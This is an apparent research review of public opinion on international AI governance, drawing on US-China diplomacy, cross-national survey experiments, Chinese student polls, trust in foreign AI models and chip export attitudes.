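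Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military action by itself.

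The agreement resembles one from late 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike (Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). The new commitment covers much more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including access through data centres in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

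Competition hasn't stopped the two governments from talking, but what they have announced requires little of them, since it neither limits the models either country can build nor lets inspectors into labs. Trump cited competition as his reason for avoiding new guardrails, so it may have affected the content of the talks more than whether they took place.

### How public opinion could limit or permit a treaty

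Trump and Xi could announce their November agreement without Senate approval. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 could block it if all 100 voted. Fathom's 49% to 41% result would do little to help a treaty reach that threshold, especially if Republican senators listened mainly to Republican voters.

Public support could also shrink during the debate. Opponents would say that the treaty gives foreigners control over American AI, and Fathom's results suggest this objection is effective. They would also say that China might cheat, which most Americans already expect, or might refuse to sign. In the climate experiments, China's refusal to sign lowered American support for a treaty.

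Doubts at home can sometimes help negotiators. An American official could truthfully tell China that the Senate won't accept a treaty without strict inspections. But this works only if China wants the treaty enough to accept the inspections, and if the Senate would approve the result.

A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can abandon it. Public opinion would then matter less for getting the agreement signed and more for keeping it in force. A later president has a reason to keep the agreement if their voters like it, and a reason to leave if those voters have heard for years that it helps China.

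An international agreement on AI may also be more politically feasible than these figures suggest. So few Americans rank AI among their most important issues that most senators probably wouldn't lose their seats over a treaty vote. Republicans who object to international coordination in a poll might accept an agreement that Trump negotiated. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a simple survey experiment could describe the same treaty to everyone and randomly vary which president signed it.

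Sargent and colleagues argue that politicians have more room to set up an institution when the public considers it legitimate. How much room they have could depend partly on the many people who chose "none of the above." If these people have no opinion, a president could win them over with a specific proposal. If they distrust every institution on the list, a treaty would have to give them a way to check that it works, such as published inspection results.

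### Does race language make agreement harder?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that it does in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. If a government aims to reach the most powerful AI first and lock in its lead, international rules could erode that lead. The government therefore has a reason to avoid binding commitments and remove safety rules that slow its companies down. Its rival sees this and does the same. Each can then use the other's behaviour to justify its own, and international meetings produce only declarations of principle.

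Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems and that countries compete over it, but argues that deregulation doesn't make countries more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, according to figures Abiri cites from 2025. A country that gives up safety rules for a lead of a few months loses more than it gains, and the United States and China both remain exposed to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that nobody can control.

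The philosopher Leonard Dung and two colleagues add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States might lose the race, or fear of losing could start a war. They see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Talk of a race could therefore help to start one. They quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a Chinese official could reasonably read as a warning about what would happen to China if it came second.

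The "mutual" part of Abiri's argument has weaker support. Werbach points out that China has been more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws, including requirements for public chatbots, so Chinese leaders evidently don't think competing with America means having no rules. But these laws may not address the catastrophic dangers that worry Abiri, and a government can regulate chatbots strictly while building military AI as fast as it can.

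Bessent comes closest to the opposite view, that a country can negotiate safety better when it is ahead. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said American labs needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

The argument about negotiation goes further than Bessent's remarks. If America is a year ahead, it can spend three months testing a model and still be ahead, while a country level with its rival may feel it can't spare three days. The leader can also offer things its rival wants, such as chips, and its experts know more about which tests work. The rival also has less reason to stall the talks if stalling won't help it catch up.

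The Geneva talks give this argument some support. China wanted relief from export controls, so America's advantage in chips gave it something to bargain with. But Singer argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. If the United States refuses such deals, it is less clear what its lead would help it gain in negotiations.

The leading country must also be willing to use its advantage to slow down. In September, Trump instead argued that new guardrails would put American leadership at risk. If each improvement in America's position becomes another reason not to give it up, the United States will never find the right time to negotiate.

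Abiri and Bessent also disagree about how long a lead lasts. Abiri looks at model performance, where gaps have closed within months. Bessent has said that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Both could be right if Chinese companies can copy methods faster than they can make chips. In that case, the United States would have lasting leverage through chips but could not count on much safer or more capable models than China's.

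Neither argument depends on what voters think, but public opinion could strengthen Abiri's. A politician who has told voters for years that America must win at all costs will find it harder to explain why he has agreed to limits. In Schweinberger's experiment, the accusation that ordinary trading partners break their promises was enough to turn Americans against trade agreements. A politician who makes the same accusation about AI may later find that voters oppose an agreement he wants.

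Werbach distinguishes between a race that a country can lead and one that it can win. The Biden administration saw AI as a race with no clear finish, so America could try to stay ahead while working with China on shared dangers. The Trump administration has presented it as a race with a winner. RAND asked how important it was for America to be "the world leader", which fits either view. An experiment could give one random group a message about staying ahead and another a message about winning, then ask both whether they would support an AI treaty with inspections.

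## Do people in China and other countries see it the same way?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from the United States, one of the two countries in the supposed race. Germany and Brazil are not in that race, and for people in China the rival is the United States. Two large conjoint experiments have asked people in several countries, including China, what kind of AI rules they want. In the more recent one, people in five of the seven countries slightly preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference.

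### Choosing between sets of rules

In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals: three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. A computer varied three features at random. One choice looked like this:

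| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | National level | International level |

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals for safety 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They chose international rules 2.9 points more often than national ones, and government rules 2.9 points more often than rules developed by technology firms.

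These gaps considerably understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs the two proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect people's choice. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, the published figures imply that people picked the safety one about 61% of the time. When one was international and the other national, they picked the international one only about 53% of the time.

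The table gives the gaps for each country in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the second option, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
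| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

### Safety or innovation?

Americans preferred safety by more than the seven-country average, although their politicians often talk about the AI race. This doesn't show how that talk has affected their views, because without it they might have preferred safety by as much as the British did.

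In China and India, the preference for safety was so small that it could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in countries with large AI industries and more recent economic development may care more about growth. When asked whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents gave the highest average answer of the seven countries, 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, so their weak preference for safety doesn't reflect hostility to rules. Some of this enthusiasm is probably just a habit of giving high ratings in surveys, because they also rated every proposal in the experiment higher than people elsewhere did. The choices between proposals are better evidence, because respondents had to reject one of each pair however highly they rated both.

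Students at China's two most prestigious universities also support rules for AI but are reluctant to slow it down. *Survey*, an article by Corvino and Li (2024) in the journal China Brief, reports the answers of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University in April 2024. 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. For comparison, Corvino and Li cite American polls from 2023 that found 51% to 61% in favour of a pause.

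Another Chinese survey, by the Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI, found an even wider gap between the two kinds of measure. According to Corvino and Li, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A campaign for required testing would probably start with much more public support in China than one for a pause.

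Only 17% of the students were worried that AI could threaten the human race, the danger that the universal-humanity frame usually describes, and 64% were not. They ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. But when Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These answers can be consistent, because a student can think extinction is unlikely and still consider it the worst thing AI could do.

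### Optimism and the fear of falling behind

Optimism about AI in China may not explain these results. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. *China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk essay that cites these figures, argues that such questions can't separate enthusiasm from fear of being left out.

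The argument starts with the mass layoffs of the late 1990s, when more than 24 million workers in state industry lost their jobs. Many people concluded that economic change was unstoppable and that anyone who missed it would get no help. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality. The last bus was once learning English, then coding, and now it is AI. Because refusing AI seems impossible, someone who thinks this way may tell a pollster that it is beneficial. According to the essay, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs.

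The same fear also exists at the national level. Chinese leaders since Mao Zedong have repeated the saying that "those who fall behind get beaten", and schools teach that foreign powers humiliated the Qing dynasty because it missed the industrial revolution. This is close to the national-competition frame, although the lesson is more about China's survival than about defeating America. If most Chinese adults learned it as children, it could help explain why so few put safety ahead of innovation. However, the essay is a historical interpretation, and its author did not test whether people who believe the saying answer questions about AI rules differently.

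### National or international rules?

The 95% interval for the American result on international rules runs from about 1 point in favour of national rules to 2 points in favour of international ones, so any average preference among Americans is tiny. An average near zero could still come from two opposing groups cancelling out. In Fathom's poll, Republicans were the only group that preferred American control to international coordination. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made little difference to people's choices, but they measured ideology with questions about equality, ownership and welfare, which don't always match party loyalty.

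Among Chinese respondents, national rules were about 4 points more popular than international ones, and the difference from Americans is far too large to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two dominant AI powers are less willing to accept international rules, as earlier research on trade and the environment would predict. Their data fit that explanation, but only two of the seven countries are dominant powers, and those two differ from the other five in many ways.

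The explanation also has trouble accounting for the difference between China and the United States. Schweinberger (2022), a separate paper from the one on broken promises, compared parallel experiments in the two countries and found the opposite difference on trade. Its results supported the idea that citizens of a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation with a rising rival than the rival's citizens are, because they worry more about who gains. By that logic, Americans should have been more reluctant on AI. However, a trade deal with one country is quite different from rules agreed by many, and a Chinese citizen might welcome the first and distrust the second.

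Trust in the Chinese government may be a better explanation. Chinese respondents preferred government rules to rules from technology firms by 10.5 points, the largest gap in the seven countries. People who want their government in charge may see no reason to involve foreigners, especially if they trust foreign governments less. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese both trust their own government most and the rival's least.

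The preference for national rules is not strong enough to rule out an agreement. Adding up the published estimates for China gives the predicted share of the time that people would choose each kind of proposal:

| Proposal (all developed by governments) | Predicted share choosing it in China |
|---|---|
| National rules for safety | 58% |
| National rules for innovation | 57% |
| International rules for safety | 54% |
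| International rules for innovation | 53% |

All four are above the neutral 50%, while the companies' proposals are all below it. The Chinese public would apparently prefer an international agreement between governments to leaving the matter to companies.

### Cooperating with the United States

Corvino and Li asked students whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Nearly 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. The 61% is probably the most encouraging figure from China for anyone who wants the two countries to negotiate, but students who think safety requires cooperation might still oppose any particular concession. Because the question is worded negatively, the 61% may also include some students who think AI will be unsafe whether or not the countries cooperate. There can't be many of them, since so few students expected AI to do more harm than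 good.

People can also believe that the two countries must cooperate and still prefer national rules. The governments could share test results or warn each other about accidents while each wrote its own laws.

Broader surveys suggest that many Chinese people separate their opinion of America from their opinion of working with it. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that only 17% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend in spring 2025, but a majority wanted their government to combine cooperation with containment. In Tsinghua CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, respondents thought America was trying to hold back China's development but still supported economic cooperation with it. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, surveyed 2,506 people between late October 2025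 and 1 January 2026 and found that the Chinese public still held negative opinions of the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment during the same months.

None of these three surveys shows how people would react to an AI treaty. But people with a low opinion of America supported other kinds of cooperation with it, so it is less likely that dislike of America alone explains the preference for national rules.

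### Rules for military AI

The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 points for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. One explanation is that weapons cross borders, so a country that restrains only itself gets little protection. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules on warfare, and Americans again had no clear preference. Support for international rules on warfare was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments would matter most to a treaty on military AI.

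The wording of the survey may have contributed to the result. Before the proposals on each subject, Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents a short introduction to its benefits and risks. The introduction on the workplace mentioned lost jobs, the one on policing mentioned bias and privacy, and the one on warfare mentioned "arms races, and compliance with international laws of war". Respondents who have just read about international law may find international rules more natural. Everyone saw the same introductions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of the subject. The researchers could have tested this by removing the reference to arms races and law for a random half of the sample.

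There is some evidence that people don't hold the preference for international rules firmly. Lundgren and Tallberg presented the three subjects in random order, and the preference was 2.8 points stronger for the last subject than for the first. That difference is about as large as the average preference. People may have become more open to international rules as they thought about the problem, or they may have started paying more attention to that line of the table. The preference for safety over innovation did not depend significantly on the order.

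### Is this a preference for humanity over nation?

The results from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain don't show that appeals to all humanity work better outside the two leading powers, because nobody in the experiment read such an appeal. The introduction described both kinds of rules in deliberately dry terms, with international rules "agreed internationally by many countries" and national ones "set nationally by each country".

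People can also want international rules for national reasons. A Brazilian might reason that American and Chinese companies build most of the AI used in Brazil, that Brazil alone could never control them, and that a treaty would help protect her country. A speech about Brazilian independence could increase her support for the treaty, while one about human survival might have little effect on her.

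Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules. Those who disagreed had, on average, little preference between national and international rules. This is mildly good news for campaigners, because the people least attached to international cooperation in general are not solidly against it on AI. But this is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a speech in favour of cooperation would move someone from the second group to the first.

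### Who writes the agreement

The other large experiment asked people about global AI agreements and did name particular countries. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of slides, describe a survey of 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The six countries account for more than three-quarters of global investment in AI. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals that varied in four ways:

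- how many of the world's 195 countries would take part (40, 80, 120 or 160)
- who would lead the writing of the agreement (the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together)
- how strictly anyone would enforce it (globally, multilaterally, domestically or not at all)
- what it would cover, from personal data to autonomous weapons

People in all six countries preferred the United Nations to lead, and neither Americans nor Chinese people favoured an agreement led by their own government over one led by the UN. People also preferred agreements with some enforcement. They preferred agreements with more members too, as Americans had in Nair and Peyton's vaccine experiment. The effects were moderate, with most marginal means between about 40% and 55%, so no single feature determined which agreement people chose.

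The feature that specifies who leads the agreement is closer to a national frame than anything in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Suppose an American sees two otherwise identical agreements, one led by the UN and one led by China. The word "China" may remind her of the AI race, spying or broken promises, much as a speech would. If her choices differ, then naming China caused the difference.

Framing does not fully explain this, though. Whoever writes an agreement can influence what it says, so an American who rejects the Chinese version may be making a sensible guess about its contents. To isolate the effect of naming a country, an experimenter would have to show everyone the full text of the same agreement and randomly vary which government they were told had proposed it.

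Other research suggests that people dislike control by any great power, not just by a rival. In an experiment in Brazil and France, Arias and Hulvey (2024) found that Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's reputation but made the organisation seem less legitimate. American leadership of international organisations also made them seem less legitimate, which surprised the researchers. An AI treaty might therefore lose support abroad if Washington presented it as a victory for American leadership, though a president might want to sell it that way at home.

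Gallego and colleagues also compared nationalist respondents with others by counting how many of six proposals each person supported. They single out young people and the highly educated as more supportive of global AI governance. They don't list nationalism among the notable differences, so the experiment isn't evidence that nationalists reject AI agreements.

Gallego and colleagues found that people named autonomous weapons and lost jobs as their greatest concerns about AI, but in the experiment preferred agreements about personal data. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest that people may think governance works better for privacy. If so, a message that makes military AI sound more frightening could raise concern without raising support for a treaty, unless it also gives people a reason to believe the treaty would work.

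### How far to trust surveys from China

Some of the students Corvino and Li surveyed may have given politically safe answers, since Chinese respondents have reasons to be careful about political questions. The answers were anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid between 3 and 20 yuan. Corvino and Li note that the politically sensitive questions were the two on government regulation and cooperation with the United States, and that the majority answer to both matched the government's position.

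Support for cooperating with America on AI has, if anything, become a safer answer for Chinese survey respondents since then. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. If a new survey found more support for cooperation, the increase could reflect a change in official policy as much as a change in people's views.

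The students' answers are worth taking seriously for two reasons. Support for regulating AI is also high in the United States, where people can oppose it without fear. And more students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as their top AI risk than any other, an answer that someone trying to please a government with cameras in every major city would be unlikely to choose.

A bigger limitation is that these students' views tell us little about those of a factory worker in Henan, though they are worth knowing because many of the students will have influential jobs. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country sample, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these. The Chinese part of that sample also skews towards educated and better-off people. Before weighting, 46% had or expected a university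 degree and only 11% had low incomes. It is an online panel, so people in poor rural areas had less chance of taking part.

Fear of the authorities is less of a problem in a conjoint experiment, because no single choice reveals much about the respondent. A Chinese participant who picks a proposal with international rules might have liked its other two features. But the design doesn't eliminate the problem, because someone who wants to appear loyal can always choose the option with "government authorities" in it, and that was the strongest preference in the Chinese results.

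### Testing messages outside the United States

To find out whether national or humanity language changes minds in these countries, researchers have to vary the message itself. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo examined three other types of argument in the same six countries between April and August 2024: that AI is risky, that regulating it is costly, and that someone other than the government could regulate it. All three could affect support for regulation across many policies in most of the countries. The argument about costs lowered support the most.

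Gallego and Kuo did not test arguments about national rivalry or a shared human danger. But falling behind another country is one possible drawback of regulation, so their result fits the American polls in which support for moving quickly on AI rose when the question said rules could put China ahead. It also suggests that opponents of AI rules in Germany or Japan may not need to invoke a foreign rival, if ordinary warnings about costs already work.

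In China, the government strongly influences which frames people hear. China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, contrasts the American plan for "Winning the Race" with China's proposals, which it says treat AI as "a global public good" whose risks and benefits cross borders. This is the universal-humanity frame, but the newspaper's main audience is foreign. People in China also hear the lesson about falling behind. We can't tell from the Chinese preference for national rules which of the two messages has been more persuasive.

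Two experiments on topics other than AI suggest different answers about how easily framing changes minds in China. In *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu showed people state television news about issues on which the government had substantially changed its position, and concluded that the framing could shift their attitudes. *Framing Foreign Aid*, a working paper from the research group AidData, describes a pre-registered experiment on 2,959 Chinese respondents that tested the three ways the People's Daily usually justifies foreign aid: economic benefits, political gains and humanitarian concern. None of them changed average support. The first two appeal to the nation and the third to people everywhere, so this is one of the closer parallels to the AI frames.

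The results may differ because some of the arguments were more familiar than others. When a government reverses its policy, people need a new explanation, which they get from television. The arguments for foreign aid had been in the People's Daily for years, and support for aid was already high before anyone read them again. Messages about catching up with America in technology are probably at least as familiar to Chinese respondents. It might be new to them, and so have an effect, to hear that AI safety would keep China from falling behind, for example because unreliable systems would hold back its companies.

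## How do national frames affect views of foreign AI labs?

A foreign lab is a company or institute that develops AI outside the respondent's own country. An American can distrust China's government, admire the engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and use its chatbot to plan a holiday. When pollsters report "trust in Chinese AI", it's often unclear whether people were judging the lab, the government that regulates it or the product it sells. The difference matters for policy because a treaty with China would depend mostly on trust in its government, while a rule about which chatbots American civil servants may use would depend more on trust in companies and products.

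No experiment seems to have tested whether national messages change people's views of foreign AI labs. Only one experiment seems to have tested whether such a message changes feelings about a foreign AI system. The other evidence comes from polls and from experiments that vary an AI system's stated nationality.

### Trust in governments

Li found in parallel surveys that Americans and Chinese people trust their own government most on AI governance and the rival's least. The European Union, technology firms and research institutes ranked in between. Americans therefore trusted technology firms more than they trusted the Chinese government. But Li reports on technology firms as a group, so we can't tell where a Chinese firm would rank.

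People who supported international cooperation, or who thought AI was good for society, were more trusting of a wide range of actors, including the rival government. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits and collaboration may therefore help bridge the trust gap. That would support using the universal-humanity frame, but the result is a correlation. *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), a talk on the same surveys, described people with a "globalist perspective" as trusting every actor more. They may just be trusting people, in which case a message about collaboration wouldn't make suspicious people more trusting. And if a message raised trust in both governments equally, the trust gap would stay the same.

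Whether people trust China or the United States more on AI varies by country. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) measured how much people in 25 countries trusted China, the United States, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI. The following year, Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people trusted China more than the United States or the European Union in a "striking number" of countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

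Many Americans see little difference between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, had YouGov survey 1,000 registered voters from 1 to 5 May. Asked to choose between two statements, 70% said the Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, so anything that helps one can help the other. The other 30% thought America could do business with the companies while avoiding the military. The majority view was more common among Republicans (76%) than Democrats (64%), and least common in Generation Z (58%).

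The 70% take a message about the Chinese government to be about DeepSeek too. They may have a reason other than prejudice, since a company has to obey the laws of the country it operates in. But their view means a lab could do little to win them over by publishing its safety tests.

### Which countries' models do people trust?

The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, about AI models from different countries. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports that people in 11 of the countries saw China as ahead of the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes this as a "clear majority" in each of the 11. But Chen says only that the figure was at least 40% in Canada, Britain and France, so people who saw China as ahead may have been the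 largest group in some countries but not a majority.

Americans disagreed, with 51% putting their own country ahead and 24% China. Public First published these results in June 2026, and they are close to TechNet's from November 2025. But Pew found that same month that far more Americans named China. So American opinion probably didn't swing towards China between the TechNet and Pew polls, and the differences more likely come from the wording, the answer options or the samples.

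Public First also calculated "net trust" in each country's models by subtracting the percentage of people who distrusted them from the percentage who trusted them. Japan, which is not one of the two countries usually described as racing, came first with +22. The United States came second with +16, and China tenth with −8. Many people who thought China had the most capable AI therefore did not trust it.

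A net trust score of −8 for Chinese models could mean 6% trust and 14% distrust, or 40% trust and 48% distrust. The Next Web reports that China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. More people seem to have been indifferent to American models. Only 19% of non-Americans distrusted them. With a net score of about +16, that would mean roughly 35% trusted them and nearly half took no side.

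The ranking is slightly unfair to China because people trusted models from their own country most, and there were Americans and Japanese in the sample but no Chinese. This can't explain much of the 24-point gap, though. Suppose that each country counts equally and that Chinese respondents would have given their own models a very generous +60. Adding them as a sixteenth country would raise China's score to

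(15 × −8 + 60) / 16 ≈ −4.

None of this shows the effect of a frame. Someone in Canada may distrust Chinese models because of speeches about the AI race, a news story about data security, or a lack of experience with them. Rivalry between countries also doesn't seem to be people's biggest worry. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of respondents in the same poll put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose geopolitical rivalries.

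### Using AI that one distrusts

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the US app charts in January 2025, eight months after the Gingrich-linked poll found that most voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to honour an AI agreement. Many Americans must have been willing to try a product from a country whose government they distrusted. But an app can top the charts while the great majority of the public never installs it, and people who download it out of curiosity may soon delete it.

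People who already use AI seem fairly open to Chinese models. In a survey of more than 1,000 users worldwide by the consultancy Artificial Analysis, 71% of the Americans and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to adopt them, according to Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*. However, more than half of the American and European respondents would use them only on servers outside Chinese control, which is possible because developers such as DeepSeek let anyone download and run their models. These respondents were apparently less worried about the model than about who could see their data, a distinction that a poll question about "trust in Chinese AI" would miss.

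ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues that Chinese models are spreading abroad despite their censorship. When journalists and researchers tested Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, it refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen massacre and human rights violations in Xinjiang. But people who use a model for tasks like making spreadsheets may never encounter the censorship.

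American products show the same gap between trust and use. In the Public First poll, most people who distrusted US models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry. Trust peaked in October 2025 and then fell, while the share of people who said they used AI kept rising. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the year. We therefore can't conclude from low trust in a foreign lab that people will avoid its products, or from wide use that they have come to trust it.

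### Selling chips to China

A voter who uses DeepSeek might still oppose American companies selling it chips. In the American Compass survey, 58% wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would allow sales of only the less advanced ones, and 9% would allow sales of the best. More Republicans (67%) than Democrats (50%) supported a total ban, and Republicans were also more supportive of export controls in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

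American Compass campaigns for a total ban on chip sales to China, and the wording of its poll may have slightly raised support for one. The argument for prohibiting sales included a rebuttal to the other side, that China would never let an American company control its market, while the argument for selling included no rebuttal. But the pollsters then offered everyone who chose prohibition a compromise on older chips, with arguments for and against it, and 58% of the whole sample still wanted a total ban.

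The survey also asked people who favoured restrictions which argument for them was the most compelling.

| Argument | Would ban all sales | Would sell only less advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime | 44% | 26% |
| China will steal the technology and push American companies out | 18% | 29% |
| America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead | 17% | 18% |
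| None of these are good arguments | 21% | 27% |

Fewer than one in five people in either group chose the AI race as a reason. Far more supporters of a total ban chose the danger of AI under an authoritarian government, which suggests that the national-security frame fits their view of China better than the national-competition frame does. But people often choose a reason after they have made up their minds, so the table doesn't show which argument leads people to support a ban.

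When asked how important it was to win the AI race, 25% of the survey's respondents chose the answer that AI is not a race and "everyone benefits from technological progress". This is a hopeful version of the universal-humanity frame. Among both Democrats and Generation Z, 35% chose it. The few pollsters who offer this option may find less enthusiasm for the race than those who ask only how much it matters.

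American Compass classified 39% of voters as strong "China Hawks", meaning they saw China as a rival or adversary, wanted to keep out Chinese investment, and opposed chip exports. Shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing, 55% of these hawks wanted him to seek a deal for more economic cooperation, while only 24% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Hawks who favoured cooperation therefore made up about 21% of all voters (0.39 × 0.55), more than the 12% who gave the friendly answer to all three questions.

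The hawks' answers are consistent, because a person can want to sell China soybeans but not chips. Some hawks may also have trusted Trump to get a good deal. Either way, the poll gives politicians who favour chip controls little reason to assume their supporters would reject every agreement with China. However, the poll didn't include a question about an AI safety agreement, and economic cooperation has an obvious appeal that AI inspections lack.

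### Changing only the stated nationality

DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in price, style, censorship and much else, so a comparison of the two can't show how much nationality matters. An experimenter can solve this by giving everyone the same AI system and changing only where they think it comes from.

In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst ran an experiment with 403 Americans, reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). Participants first gave their opinion on one of two claims, that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. They then read about a new AI model, which was described to a random half of them as "DiscoveryAI" from an American company and to the rest as "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. After rating how much they trusted the model, they debated the claim with it for three rounds. Both models were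 actually OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

Compared with the American label, the Chinese label lowered "human-like trust", the belief that the model was honest and well-meaning, by a modest 0.26 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who read the American label would have a higher trust score than a randomly chosen person who read the Chinese label about 57% of the time. The label had no detectable effect on "functionality trust", the belief that the model worked well.

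The chatbot's supposed origin made no detectable difference to the debates. Participants' opinions moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the supposedly Chinese model persuaded people about as well as the American one. Of the 1,209 messages participants wrote, only ten disparaged the AI or its origin, four in the American group and six in the Chinese. Liu and colleagues had expected the most defensively nationalistic participants to resist the Chinese model in particular. Those participants were harder to persuade, but they resisted both models equally.

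There are several reasons not to conclude that nationality is irrelevant:

- The test of persuasion could rule out only differences larger than about 0.28 standard deviations. The arms-race-risk message in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment had an effect of about 0.16, so a label could matter as much as that message did without showing up here.
- Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who failed memory checks on the model's name and country. The number of messages implies that 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group, so the exclusions may have fallen mostly on the American side. If so, the two groups were no longer quite alike.
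- Neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. A Chinese chatbot arguing about Taiwan or chip exports might meet more resistance.
- Both descriptions were flattering, and presented the model as a triumph of its country's innovation. Nobody read that China was a threat.

The last point may explain why another label did reduce persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was biased against their party. Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans may feel less hostile to a distant country than to the other party. But the messages also differed, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read an accusation and Liu and colleagues' participants read an advertisement. Politicians'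 statements about Chinese AI are usually more like the accusation.

People can also prefer a domestic AI system for reasons other than patriotism. In the four consumer studies in *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), people were more likely to adopt AI-written content from a domestic system when it was about their own country, but not when it was about a foreign one. They believed a domestic system would have more knowledge of domestic matters. Patriotism would presumably have led them to prefer it on every topic. Efforts to adapt the foreign system to the local market could also reduce the preference.

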